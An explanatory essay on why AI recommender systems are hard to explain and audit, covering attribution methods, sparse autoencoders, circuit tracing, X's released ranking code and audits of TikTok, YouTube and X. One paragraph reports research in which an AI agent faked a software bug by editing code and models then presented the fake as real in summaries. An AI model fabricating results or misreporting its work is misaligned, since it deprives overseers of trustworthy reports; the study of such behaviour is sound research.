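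Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One was LIME, which makes many small changes to an input, records the outputs and fits a simple formula to them. For a neural network that sorted news stories by topic, they compared the methods' lists of the 11 most important words. For most pairs of methods, under 10% of the words were in the same position on both lists. Agreement was much higher in some other cases. LIME and a version of SHAP ranked regions of photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rankings from two methods that rank individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

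Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things. LIME describes how the model behaves near the actual input, while SHAP divides the difference between the model's output and a baseline among the input features. Many users don't seem to choose between methods on this basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing what to do.

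*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that controls how much explanation methods disagree about them. This would reduce confusion for engineers, but explanations can agree without being useful. Two methods could both assign ½ to each of the bank's inputs, and the applicant still wouldn't know how losing her job would affect the bank's decision.

Retraining a model can also change which inputs it relies on. If income and house value usually rise together, one version may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on house value. A ranking of inputs by importance that is faithful to each version therefore can't be stable across them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a short, computer-checked proof that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete, where complete means that it puts all the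 inputs in order. To stay faithful and stable, a method would sometimes have to report a tie.

People can also design models so that post-hoc explanations of them mislead, for example by making a biased model look fair.

Rudin claims that post-hoc explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. She also points out that an explanation can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

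Rudin's example is a good warning, but her general claim is too strong, because an account can leave things out without being false. "If you lost your job, the model would refuse you" is true of the AND model, though far from a full description. Her objection does apply when someone presents an explanation as showing how the model reached its output, but has checked only that the explanation's outputs match the model's.

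### Finding features inside a network

To learn how a model reached its output, engineers have to look at the calculation itself. The main obstacle in neural networks is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers often separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that they train on the values inside the first.

Researchers run the original network on a large amount of text and record the list of values, *h*, that one layer produces for each token. The autoencoder turns *h* into a much longer list, *f*, of numbers that are zero or positive. It then rebuilds *h* by adding up a set of learned directions, each multiplied by its number in *f*. In a common version, training minimises

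‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

where *ĥ* is the rebuilt version and each direction has length 1. The first part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the second pushes most of the numbers in *f* to zero.

In the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found, five features share two dimensions. Suppose the layer's values are (1, 0), one of the pentagon's corners. The autoencoder could represent them with that corner's feature at strength 1, or with the two neighbouring features at about 1.6 each, since their sideways parts cancel out. Both options rebuild the values exactly, but the strengths add up to 1 for the single feature and about 3.2 for the pair, so the penalty is lower for the single feature.

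Researchers then read the passages that make a feature most active and give it a label, such as "Texas". A label is only a guess until someone changes the feature in the original network and checks that the output changes as expected. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that one unit of an autoencoder may still mix unrelated concepts, and that in very large autoencoders several units may capture the same concept.

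That paper is one of the first attempts to use sparse autoencoders on recommenders, and *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) addresses the same problem. Recommenders pose an added difficulty because relevance depends on how a user's embedding combines with an item's. Suppose a film's embedding is (1, 0.1) and an autoencoder rebuilds it as (1, 0). The error looks tiny, but for a user with the embedding (1, 10), it lowers the film's score from 2 to 1, which could easily move the film off the screen. So features that describe the films well may still leave out something that determines what a user sees.

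### Tracing a calculation

A list of active features does not show how the network uses them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to follow the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model Anthropic released in October 2024.

The researchers first trained a set of 30 million sparse features to replace most of the model's neurons. For each prompt, they copied over the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and added corrections wherever the replacement's values differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output, removed the weak connections, and grouped features with similar meanings. This produced a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. Because the diagram describes the replacement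 rather than the original model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the same features in the original.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also relied partly on a direct association between Dallas and Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because the replacement should not have changed the answer if the model had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin.

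Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from the successes. Even in those, they think they found a small fraction of what the model was doing. Nobody can interpret the correction terms, and the diagrams do not explain why the attention patterns are as they are.

### Asking the model

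Researchers can also ask a language model how it reached its answer, which takes much less work than tracing circuits. Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on the sum 36 + 59. One set of features in the model estimated the approximate size of the total, and another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model described the one taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is valid, but the model had not used it. The model probably learned to describe addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately.

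In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) partly explain when a model can report on its own processing. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in a layer's values that, on average across a thousand varied prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at any moment, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the layer's values.

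This small part seems to matter a lot for reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" became active, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped that direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps worked on 70% of a set of two-step factual prompts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

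These word directions also seem to control what the model reports. In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into the part made of word directions and the remainder, which held about 93% of the variation. Swapping in the word-direction part of another concept put that concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

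A model's answer about what it is doing can come from a different part of the calculation than the behaviour it describes. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In a similar test, a swap changed the model's answer about the length of a line of text but did not change where it broke its own lines. These experiments used only eight and eleven passages, and the researchers caused the mismatches themselves.

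Reasoning that a model writes out before it answers may be more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards, because the model can use that reasoning to reach its answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by suppressing the most active word directions while the model solved school maths problems. Its performance fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, which suggests that it relied partly on the written steps. This does not show that the steps included everything that influenced the answer.

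Models also sometimes misreport what they have done, even when the record is in front of them. Gurnee and colleagues used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent failed to find a software bug and faked one by editing the code. They put Haiku 4.5 in the agent's place and asked for a progress summary. Another model graded the summaries from 0, for openly admitting the fabrication, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the researchers trained Haiku to reflect on principles such as honesty. A grader can check a summary of actions against the transcript, but checking a stated reason takes experiments like the ones on addition and Spanish.

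Suppose the makers of the walking app add a chatbot, and the woman asks it why the message came at six. It might reply that she had been sitting all afternoon and that the evening was dry. But if the chatbot is a separate model with no access to the recommender's calculation, its answer is a guess, like the one she gave her friend.

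## Why is the system around the model hard to reverse engineer?

Even if the engineer could read the model behind the six o'clock message perfectly, the model alone might not explain the timing. It could have scored four o'clock higher than six, but another team's rule, which holds messages back while the phone's calendar shows a meeting, could have delayed the message until the woman's meeting ended at six.

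Danaher would call the app a small algorithmic ecosystem. An engineer could easily find one calendar rule, but a large platform has a great many such parts, and changing one often alters what the others do.

### Changing anything changes everything

The 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, explains why machine-learning systems are quick to build but expensive to maintain. It draws on their experience and does not measure how common each problem is. Most of what makes these systems hard to maintain also makes them hard to explain.

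The learned model is usually a small part of the system. Sculley and colleagues suggest that in a mature system built on general-purpose packages, machine learning may make up at most 5% of the code. The rest moves data into and out of those packages.

Programmers normally try to divide software into parts that they can change separately. This works badly for a learned model, because training sets all the parameters together. If engineers add an input, remove one or measure one differently, the best values for all the parameters may change. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement, or the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

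Improving one part of the system can make another part work worse. Suppose the walking app's step counter misses half of everyone's steps, and the model has learned to compensate by doubling the count. When the sensor team fixes the counter, the model keeps doubling, so it treats someone who walked 4,000 steps as if she had walked 8,000. The app then stops sending her messages, even though the messaging team has changed nothing.

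The same can happen when a system combines several models. If one model's estimate is 2 too high and another's is 2 too low, their average is right. If engineers improve the first model so that its estimate is only 1 too high, the average becomes 0.5 too low. An engineer who tested only the improved model would not see this error.

Teams often do not know about every system that uses their model's output. Sculley and colleagues call such unknown users undeclared consumers. Suppose the walking app saves its predictions in a shared file, and the advertising team starts using them to decide who sees advertisements for running shoes. To explain one of those advertisements, someone would have to trace it back to a model whose engineers have never heard of the advertising system. Standard programming tools can list which pieces of code depend on each other, but in 2015 tools that did this for data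 were much rarer.

Users are also part of the system, and their reactions create feedback loops. In a direct loop, a model influences its own future training data. If an app never sends messages at noon, it collects no data on how people respond then. Engineers can weaken this loop by sending some messages at random times.

Hidden loops are harder to deal with because two systems influence each other through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a web page where one system picks products and another picks reviews. Improving the first system changes how people click on the reviews, and the second system changes in response. An engineer could read all the code for both systems without finding any connection between them.

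### How X assembles a feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code for its default feed, "For You". In the README (the introductory file) of its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes what happens when a user requests the feed:

1. The software looks up the user's recent engagement and other information, such as which accounts she follows.
2. It gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts she follows. Another, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts for those whose embeddings have the highest dot products with hers.
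3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen, and anything from an author she has blocked or containing a word she has muted.
4. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, estimates how likely she is to react to each remaining post in each of 15 ways, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it.
5. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results: score = Σ *wᵢ* × P(actionᵢ). Reactions such as blocking and reporting have negative weights.
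6. It lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts she does not follow.
7. It sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones. Final filters then remove deleted posts, spam, violent material and repeated branches of the same conversation.

Someone who completely understood the transformer would understand only the fourth step. If Phoenix doesn't select a post in the second step, the transformer never scores it, so understanding the transformer wouldn't explain the post's absence.

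X claims to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person devised, such as the number of replies a post received in the past hour. By this account, the transformer instead learns what makes a post relevant from sequences of past engagement. As X points out, this makes the surrounding software simpler, but it also moves more of the decision into a model that nobody can read.

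People still have to choose several heuristics, or rules of thumb: the age limit, the penalty for repeated authors, the adjustment for accounts the user does not follow, and the weights in the sum. The order of the feed depends on these choices as well as on the model's predictions.

The model might estimate a 0.10 chance that the user will like post A and a 0.01 chance that she will reply to it. For post B, the chances might be 0.04 and 0.03. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.07, so A comes first. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first.

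Post B ranks higher if a reply counts for more than three times as much as a like. So an outsider with a perfect copy of the model could not rank these two posts without knowing the weights given to replies and likes.

### What X has published

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing (2023) judged the code authentic but "highly redacted". The ranking model then used thousands of signals. The release included the weights for the model's predictions, under which a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply that the original author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets. The release left out the trained model, the data and many important settings.

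The release also showed that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. An article from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why these posts did not necessarily reach two to four times as many people. A higher score makes no difference to a post that would have come first anyway, but it may take a post that just missed the feed from no readers to thousands, whose reactions then affect its later scores. Only Twitter could know the average effect, and it would have needed to run an experiment to find out.

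Even people who read the code correctly could attribute it to the wrong part of the system. According to Messing, some concluded that Twitter was demoting tweets about Ukraine, but the code belonged to Spaces, an audio product. Others mistook a search tool's settings for the feed's ranking parameters.

In January 2026, X published its new transformer-based system. Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised to include the code for recommending advertisements and to repeat the release every four weeks. PPC Land (2026) found no advertising code, no trained model and no numerical weights. The release included the scoring formula, but without the weights readers could tell only that a reply mattered, not whether it mattered more than a like.

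The May release added code for placing advertisements and a small trained version of Phoenix, so outsiders could run retrieval and ranking from end to end. This model has two transformer layers and embeddings of 256 numbers. It shows how the stages fit together, but not what the live model relies on. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers behaved differently on unusual pictures when only their random seeds differed, and the released Phoenix model also differs from the live one in size. A developer writing as arasmehmet reviewed the May code and concluded that the missing parts prevent anyone from proving how the live system connects.

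X finally released its production weights on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"), lists them as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. A reply counts ten times as much as a like, as in the second version of the example. With these weights, A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 and B scores 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.17.

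B may still not come first. If the user does not follow B's author, the software multiplies B's score by 0.75, which gives about 0.13. If a higher-scoring post by the same author is already in the feed, the software applies another multiplier, which, according to Antipov, halves with each appearance but never falls below 0.25. If this halves B's score to about 0.06, A comes first.

The order of A and B can therefore depend on a third post. X designed the transformer so that it cannot compare candidates, which means a post's predicted probabilities don't depend on what else is in the batch. However, later steps do compare the candidates. Antipov also describes a component that reorders posts to make neighbouring ones less alike, and a boost that moves some new posts by little-known authors to around fifteenth place. Some of this boost's settings differ between experimental groups, so two users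 with identical histories could get different feeds.

| Release | Weights for the predictions | Ranking model | Among the things missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Yes | Code, without the trained model | Data, many settings, much of the safety code |
| January 2026 | No, only the formula | Code, without the trained model | Training data, advertising code |
| May 2026 | No, only the formula | Code and a small trained model | The full-size trained model, training data |
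| August 2026 | Yes | Production code for training and running it, with synthetic data | Real training data, systems that predict rule violations |

The August release still does not appear to include the trained parameters of the live model. Antipov describes the code that X uses to train and run Phoenix, along with artificial data and scaled-down configurations for experiments. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers with early access trained and ran Phoenix themselves. This is good evidence that the code works, but a new copy may rely on different patterns from the model that ranks people's feeds, especially if it was trained on different data.

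It is also hard for outsiders to know that the published code is the code X runs. In July 2026, Musk said that X would publish its entire codebase and invite third parties to check that the running system matched it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). In *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, Hutchinson (2026) points out that earlier offers of transparency fell short. Training a copy from the August code does not involve looking at the running system, so it is not the check Musk promised.

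Published code also goes out of date. In early October, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will spend on a post, and a retrieval model that looks for posts people read to the end. *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* (Tom's Guide) notes that X has not disclosed how much weight these models have compared with existing signals. Anyone who had studied the August release would have to check which of their conclusions still held.

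### What reading the code can settle

X argues for openness on the grounds that users should be able to check the system themselves. In a statement that Social Media Today quotes, the company says it wants people to find out whether it is limiting their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular posts. Alongside the August release, it began testing a tool that lets some users download the labels on their accounts and posts that might limit visibility.

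This is a real improvement on the first of these questions. A user whose posts have stopped reaching strangers may learn that X has labelled them as spam. But Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has withheld the systems that use its Grok models to predict whether a post breaks the rules. X fears that spammers would use the code to get around these systems. The fear is reasonable, but withholding the code means that a user may see a label without being able to check why the software applied it.

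Openness can also correct false beliefs about the algorithm, although the August release first created one. The weight is −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, so some readers concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X added a note saying that the weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of reports or likes a post has received. Antipov says that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 0.1 chance of liking a post and a 0.0001 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score and the chance of a report subtracts about 0.023, slightly less than half as much.

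Fairness is much harder to judge from the code. Gregor Wiedemann, who studies social media at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, criticised the January release in a statement that appears in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argues that any bias towards right-wing extremist content no longer needs to be in the source code, because the model can learn it. Training rewards the model for predicting likes, replies and reposts. If populist and right-wing posts get more of these reactions by making people angry, the model will learn to promote them without any programmer telling it to.

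Wiedemann contrasts this with earlier code, which he says directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. Messing reads the 2023 release more cautiously. It contained labels for Musk and for lists of prominent Democrats and Republicans, and Twitter used the labels to measure how product changes affected these accounts. Messing thought these measurements could influence which changes Twitter introduced, but that is different from code that raises a post's score because Musk wrote it. Twitter deleted the measuring code soon after people noticed it.

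Wiedemann is right about where a bias could be, since a system with no mention of politics in its code can still favour one side. Removing hand-made features makes this harder to spot. But his statement does not show that the live model has the bias he describes. The August weights also complicate his argument that anger helps a post, because they count heavily against a post that the model expects people to report, mute or block. Whether angry posts gain more from expected replies than they lose from expected blocks depends on the probabilities the model predicts, which are not in the code. Experiments on X's users and audits that collect the feed's output can test for such an effect.

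Messing wrote in 2023 that even someone with the code, parameters and data would probably need to audit the system, because these combine into something effectively different for each user. At the time, Twitter was raising the price of the data researchers would need for an audit to about $500,000 a year.

### When the company cannot trace it either

X's engineers can look at everything that X withholds from the public, but two reports about Facebook in 2022 suggest that inside access is not always enough to understand such a system.

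In March 2022, The Verge reported on an internal account of a fault in Facebook's feed. The feed should have demoted posts from people who repeatedly shared misinformation. In October 2021, engineers noticed that it was spreading these posts instead, and views of them rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times before they fixed the fault on 11 March. The fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect for about two years.

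Facebook's parent company, Meta, confirmed the fault. Its spokesperson said the company had detected inconsistencies in demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He said engineers had traced the cause to a software bug and fixed it, and he denied any meaningful long-term effect on the metrics. Meta and The Verge give different impressions of how serious the fault was, and outsiders could not check the figures.

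In either version, the cause was an ordinary bug. Engineers with full access to the code, the model and the data watched the feed do the opposite of what they intended for about five months before they fixed it. They knew the symptom, but the cause could have been anywhere in a very large system. They did eventually find the bug, so the case does not show that the feed was beyond anyone's understanding.

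The other report, about data, came in April 2022, when Vice's technology site Motherboard published a leaked document that privacy engineers on Facebook's advertising team had written the year before. They warned that the company lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data", so it could not confidently promise a regulator that it would not use certain data for a certain purpose. They compared the data to ink poured from a bottle into a lake, where it spreads everywhere and nobody can put it back.

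This is the problem of undeclared consumers across a whole company. If any team can use any data, engineers who want to stop one use of someone's location must first find every system that receives it, including those that receive only another model's prediction based on it.

Facebook replied that the document did not describe its extensive processes and controls for complying with privacy rules, so it was inaccurate to conclude that the company was breaking them. This is a fair answer to an accusation of lawbreaking, which an engineering document could hardly prove. But it does not contradict the engineers' statement that they could not reliably follow the data. The engineers may have exaggerated the need for better tools to get funding, but they were also best placed to know whether they could follow the data.

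Facebook's feed has gained more parts since then. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) describes a system that draws on thousands of signals and now also uses large language models, so that users can type what they want to see more or less of. Suppose someone asks for less football and a match still appears at the top of her feed. The language model may have misinterpreted her request, or it may have interpreted it correctly but the system gave more weight to her habit of watching football to the end. To tell her which, an engineer would have to examine how the system combined her request with her viewing history.

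## What can outsiders find out by testing, and what does the law entitle them to?

Outsiders can audit a platform without seeing inside it, by feeding it controlled inputs or collecting its real outputs. To test whether a request for less football outweighs a habit of watching it, someone could open two new accounts, type the request into both, play matches to the end on only one, and compare the feeds. This could show what the system responds to, but it would not explain why any particular match appeared.

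Auditors mostly rely on test accounts that software operates, histories that users donate, or browser extensions that record what users see.

### Test accounts

Researchers call automated test accounts sock puppets. Their main advantage is that researchers can control what they do. If two groups of accounts behave identically except that one watches left-wing videos and the other right-wing ones, a consistent difference between their feeds must come from those videos.

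*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 such tests. In most of them, a new account spent a day watching up to 400 videos that favoured one party, then six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.5% more content favouring their own side than accounts that started with Democratic ones. Much of the imbalance came from attack videos. Democratic accounts received anti-Democratic videos at a rate of 14.2%, compared with 5.8% for anti-Republican videos on Republican accounts.

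To test whether the Republican videos were simply more popular, the researchers used 48 models that recommend videos only by visible figures, such as likes, views and follower counts. The real imbalance was much larger than these models predicted. But the researchers could not determine the mechanism, which might be a rule inside TikTok, the supply of videos or something else. They also needed English transcripts to classify videos, and only about 23% of the different videos that TikTok recommended had one.

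A sock puppet account has to look like a real person's. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) used accounts with residential internet addresses in the United States and matching languages and time zones. Looking at a feed can also change it, because TikTok plays videos as soon as they load. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes a way to collect recommendations without registering a view. That audit used 25 accounts and excluded any that had not picked up the intended political leaning after a second round of training, so its results describe only accounts on which the training worked.

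Some auditors now use a language model to decide how a test account reacts to each video. The account can then behave more flexibly than one that follows a fixed script, but this adds a second opaque model to the test.

### Separating the user from the recommender

A sock puppet, an automated account that poses as a user, may be convincing and still not behave like any real user. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes the common criticism that an automated audit that ignores users' behaviour cannot show that the algorithm amplifies anything, because recommenders learn from what users do.

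Suppose a man watches YouTube videos with an average partisan score of 0.20, where 0 is neutral and positive scores are right-wing. A test account with the same history then clicks only on recommendations and gets videos averaging 0.12. An auditor who saw only the test account would correctly report that YouTube recommends right-wing videos, but would miss that the man chose more partisan videos than the recommendations alone would have given him.

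Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built an experiment around this comparison. They started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The others followed simple rules:

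- always play the top recommendation in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar
- play a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers repeated most of these tests, which gave them 1,304 sequences of 120 videos. They calculated

preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following account's videos

The difference was small for centrist users. But when the real person was a heavy viewer of far-right videos, the accounts that followed recommendations watched noticeably less partisan material than that person had. Every ten extra far-right videos among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.02 to 0.03, or roughly a quarter to three-eighths of the scale's standard deviation of 0.08. A test with far-left viewers gave similar results.

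In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of a centrist. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30, but some far-right videos still appeared there after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but made no difference to the sidebar.

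This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube in 2023 pushed the typical viewer towards extremes. It is weaker evidence about where people's preferences come from. The real histories came from people who had used YouTube with recommendations on, perhaps for years, so the preference measured by the formula may include the effects of earlier recommendations. Choosing at random from 30 videos shows what the sidebar offers on average, but a person can pick the most extreme one every time. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had no data from phones.

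Researchers can also copy accounts to test feed controls. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a TikTok audit in which researchers gave accounts an identical start, duplicated them, then used different controls, such as the "Not Interested" button, on the copies. The paper notes that a control could have a measurable effect and still fall short of users' expectations.

### Donated histories

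Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, then pass it on to researchers. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used the TikTok histories of 347 people who had done so. The histories covered 9.2 million views and included what each person had liked and whom they followed.

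The researchers wanted to know how many of TikTok's recommendations drew on the user's known interests. They took 1,000 videos from each of 220 users and counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions. One condition was that it shared a hashtag with a video the user had liked among the previous 50.

A little over half of the videos met at least one condition, but some matches happen by chance. When the researchers shuffled videos between users, about 20% still matched. For five automated accounts that behaved at random, 31% matched. After allowing for chance, the researchers estimated that 30% to 50% of the videos were personalised. TikTok may have shown the rest to discover new interests or to keep the feed varied.

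They then compared the users with the most and the least personalised feeds:

| Average for each group | Least personalised | Most personalised |
|---|---|---|
| Share of videos from creators the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Share of videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Share of each video the user watched | 84% | 93% |
| Share of videos the user skipped within a second | 9% | 11% |

Vombatkere and colleagues conclude that following and liking are the main drivers of personalisation, but their data do not establish this, because their definition of a personalised video includes likes and follows. Someone who likes nothing, for example, cannot receive a video that matches one they liked. An earlier experiment by Boeker and Urman provides better evidence. It used automated accounts to vary these actions separately and found that following mattered most, then liking. The Wall Street Journal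 ran over 100 automated accounts and found that viewing time alone also had a strong effect.

Donated histories, unlike sock puppets, show what TikTok recommended to actual people. But they don't show what a donor would have seen after behaving differently, or which videos TikTok considered and rejected. Donors are also volunteers, so they may not be typical users. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023) describes a system that lets donors edit their data before sharing it, which protects their privacy but may leave gaps.

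### Two feeds for the same person

A browser extension can record a user's feed while they are on the site, and researchers can then ask the user about it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). Their extension covered the page while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from.

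Milli and colleagues expressed the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations of the chronological feed's ratings. Tweets from the engagement-based feed scored 0.47 higher for expressing anger, and 0.24 higher both for partisanship and for hostility towards the reader's political opponents. If the anger ratings followed a bell curve, about 68% of the tweets in the engagement-based feed would be angrier than the average chronological one. Among political tweets only, the difference in anger was 0.75. Users reported feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents after reading tweets from the engagement-based feed.

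To test whether people simply like angry tweets, the researchers asked users if they wanted more tweets like each one. Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed scored very slightly higher overall (0.06), but its political tweets scored lower (−0.18). So at least for politics, the ranking did not give people more of what they said they wanted.

The researchers also built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user rated highest among the roughly 20 collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, almost entirely because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as in the engagement-based feed. The experiment can't show what a platform could do by ranking everything this way, because the researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose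 from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked half of them.

Comparing two feeds for one person at one moment rules out many alternative explanations, such as angry people following angry accounts. It does not capture slower effects. Twitter's ranking may have led users to follow some of those accounts, and writers may have learned from it that anger gets attention. Either effect would make the chronological feed angrier too, so the comparison would understate the ranking's effect. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

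In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a similar extension with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They asked users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, then used a language model to identify values in posts. Users' values correlated at 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm promoted among those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the figure for Republicans was slightly above zero.

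Epstein and colleagues suggest that people, especially Democrats, reply to posts they object to, and that X treats those replies as a sign of interest. This explanation fits the heavy weight X gives to predicted replies. But their data on individual engagement covered only 961 actions by 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

### Why findings expire

The X audit came out in August 2026 but describes the feed of autumn 2024. X had replaced the ranking system by the time the audit was published. The new system may promote the same values, but only another audit could show whether it does.

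Hosseinmardi and colleagues had a similar problem when studying YouTube. Most claims that YouTube radicalised people date from before 2019, when the company made major changes that it said cut viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation from recommendations by 50% to 70%. The researchers could not test the earlier claims because outsiders cannot recreate the old system, so they limit their conclusions to the period after 2019.

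In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar (2025) tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet studies, but had to change the methods because the platform and its videos had changed and the original studies had shortcomings. Findings from a single audit often held only for a short time.

An audit can go out of date even if the software stays the same. In the TikTok election study, feeds became more one-sided as the vote approached, although the test accounts started with videos from the same creators throughout. TikTok might have changed its system, or its users might have become more partisan and made different videos popular. Repeating the audit regularly would show when such a shift happened, but not always why.

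### What large platforms must disclose

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), outsiders are entitled to some information without having to use disguised accounts. Article 27 requires online platforms, apart from small firms, to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. These disclosures tell users how the feed works in general, but Article 27 doesn't entitle them to know why a particular post came first.

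Article 38 applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict, for example, someone's interests. A newest-first feed meets this requirement. So could a learned model that ranks posts by their predicted popularity among users in general, but that model might be just as hard to interpret as the personalised version. A newest-first feed also gives auditors a baseline like the one in the Twitter study.

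Under Article 40, researchers who study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or to children's wellbeing, can request publicly accessible data from these large platforms. If a national regulator has vetted them, they can also request data that is not public, which might include records of what the platform recommended and to whom. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. Regulators can also order a platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms, but the public doesn't necessarily see the explanation.

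Researchers can be legally entitled to data that a platform makes hard to get. On 5 December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision against a company for breaking the Digital Services Act (DSA). According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the Commission considered X's paid blue checkmarks deceptive and its register of advertisements inadequate. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* explains the third breach, which was that researchers could no longer collect data independently and X's own procedure for granting access was full of obstacles.

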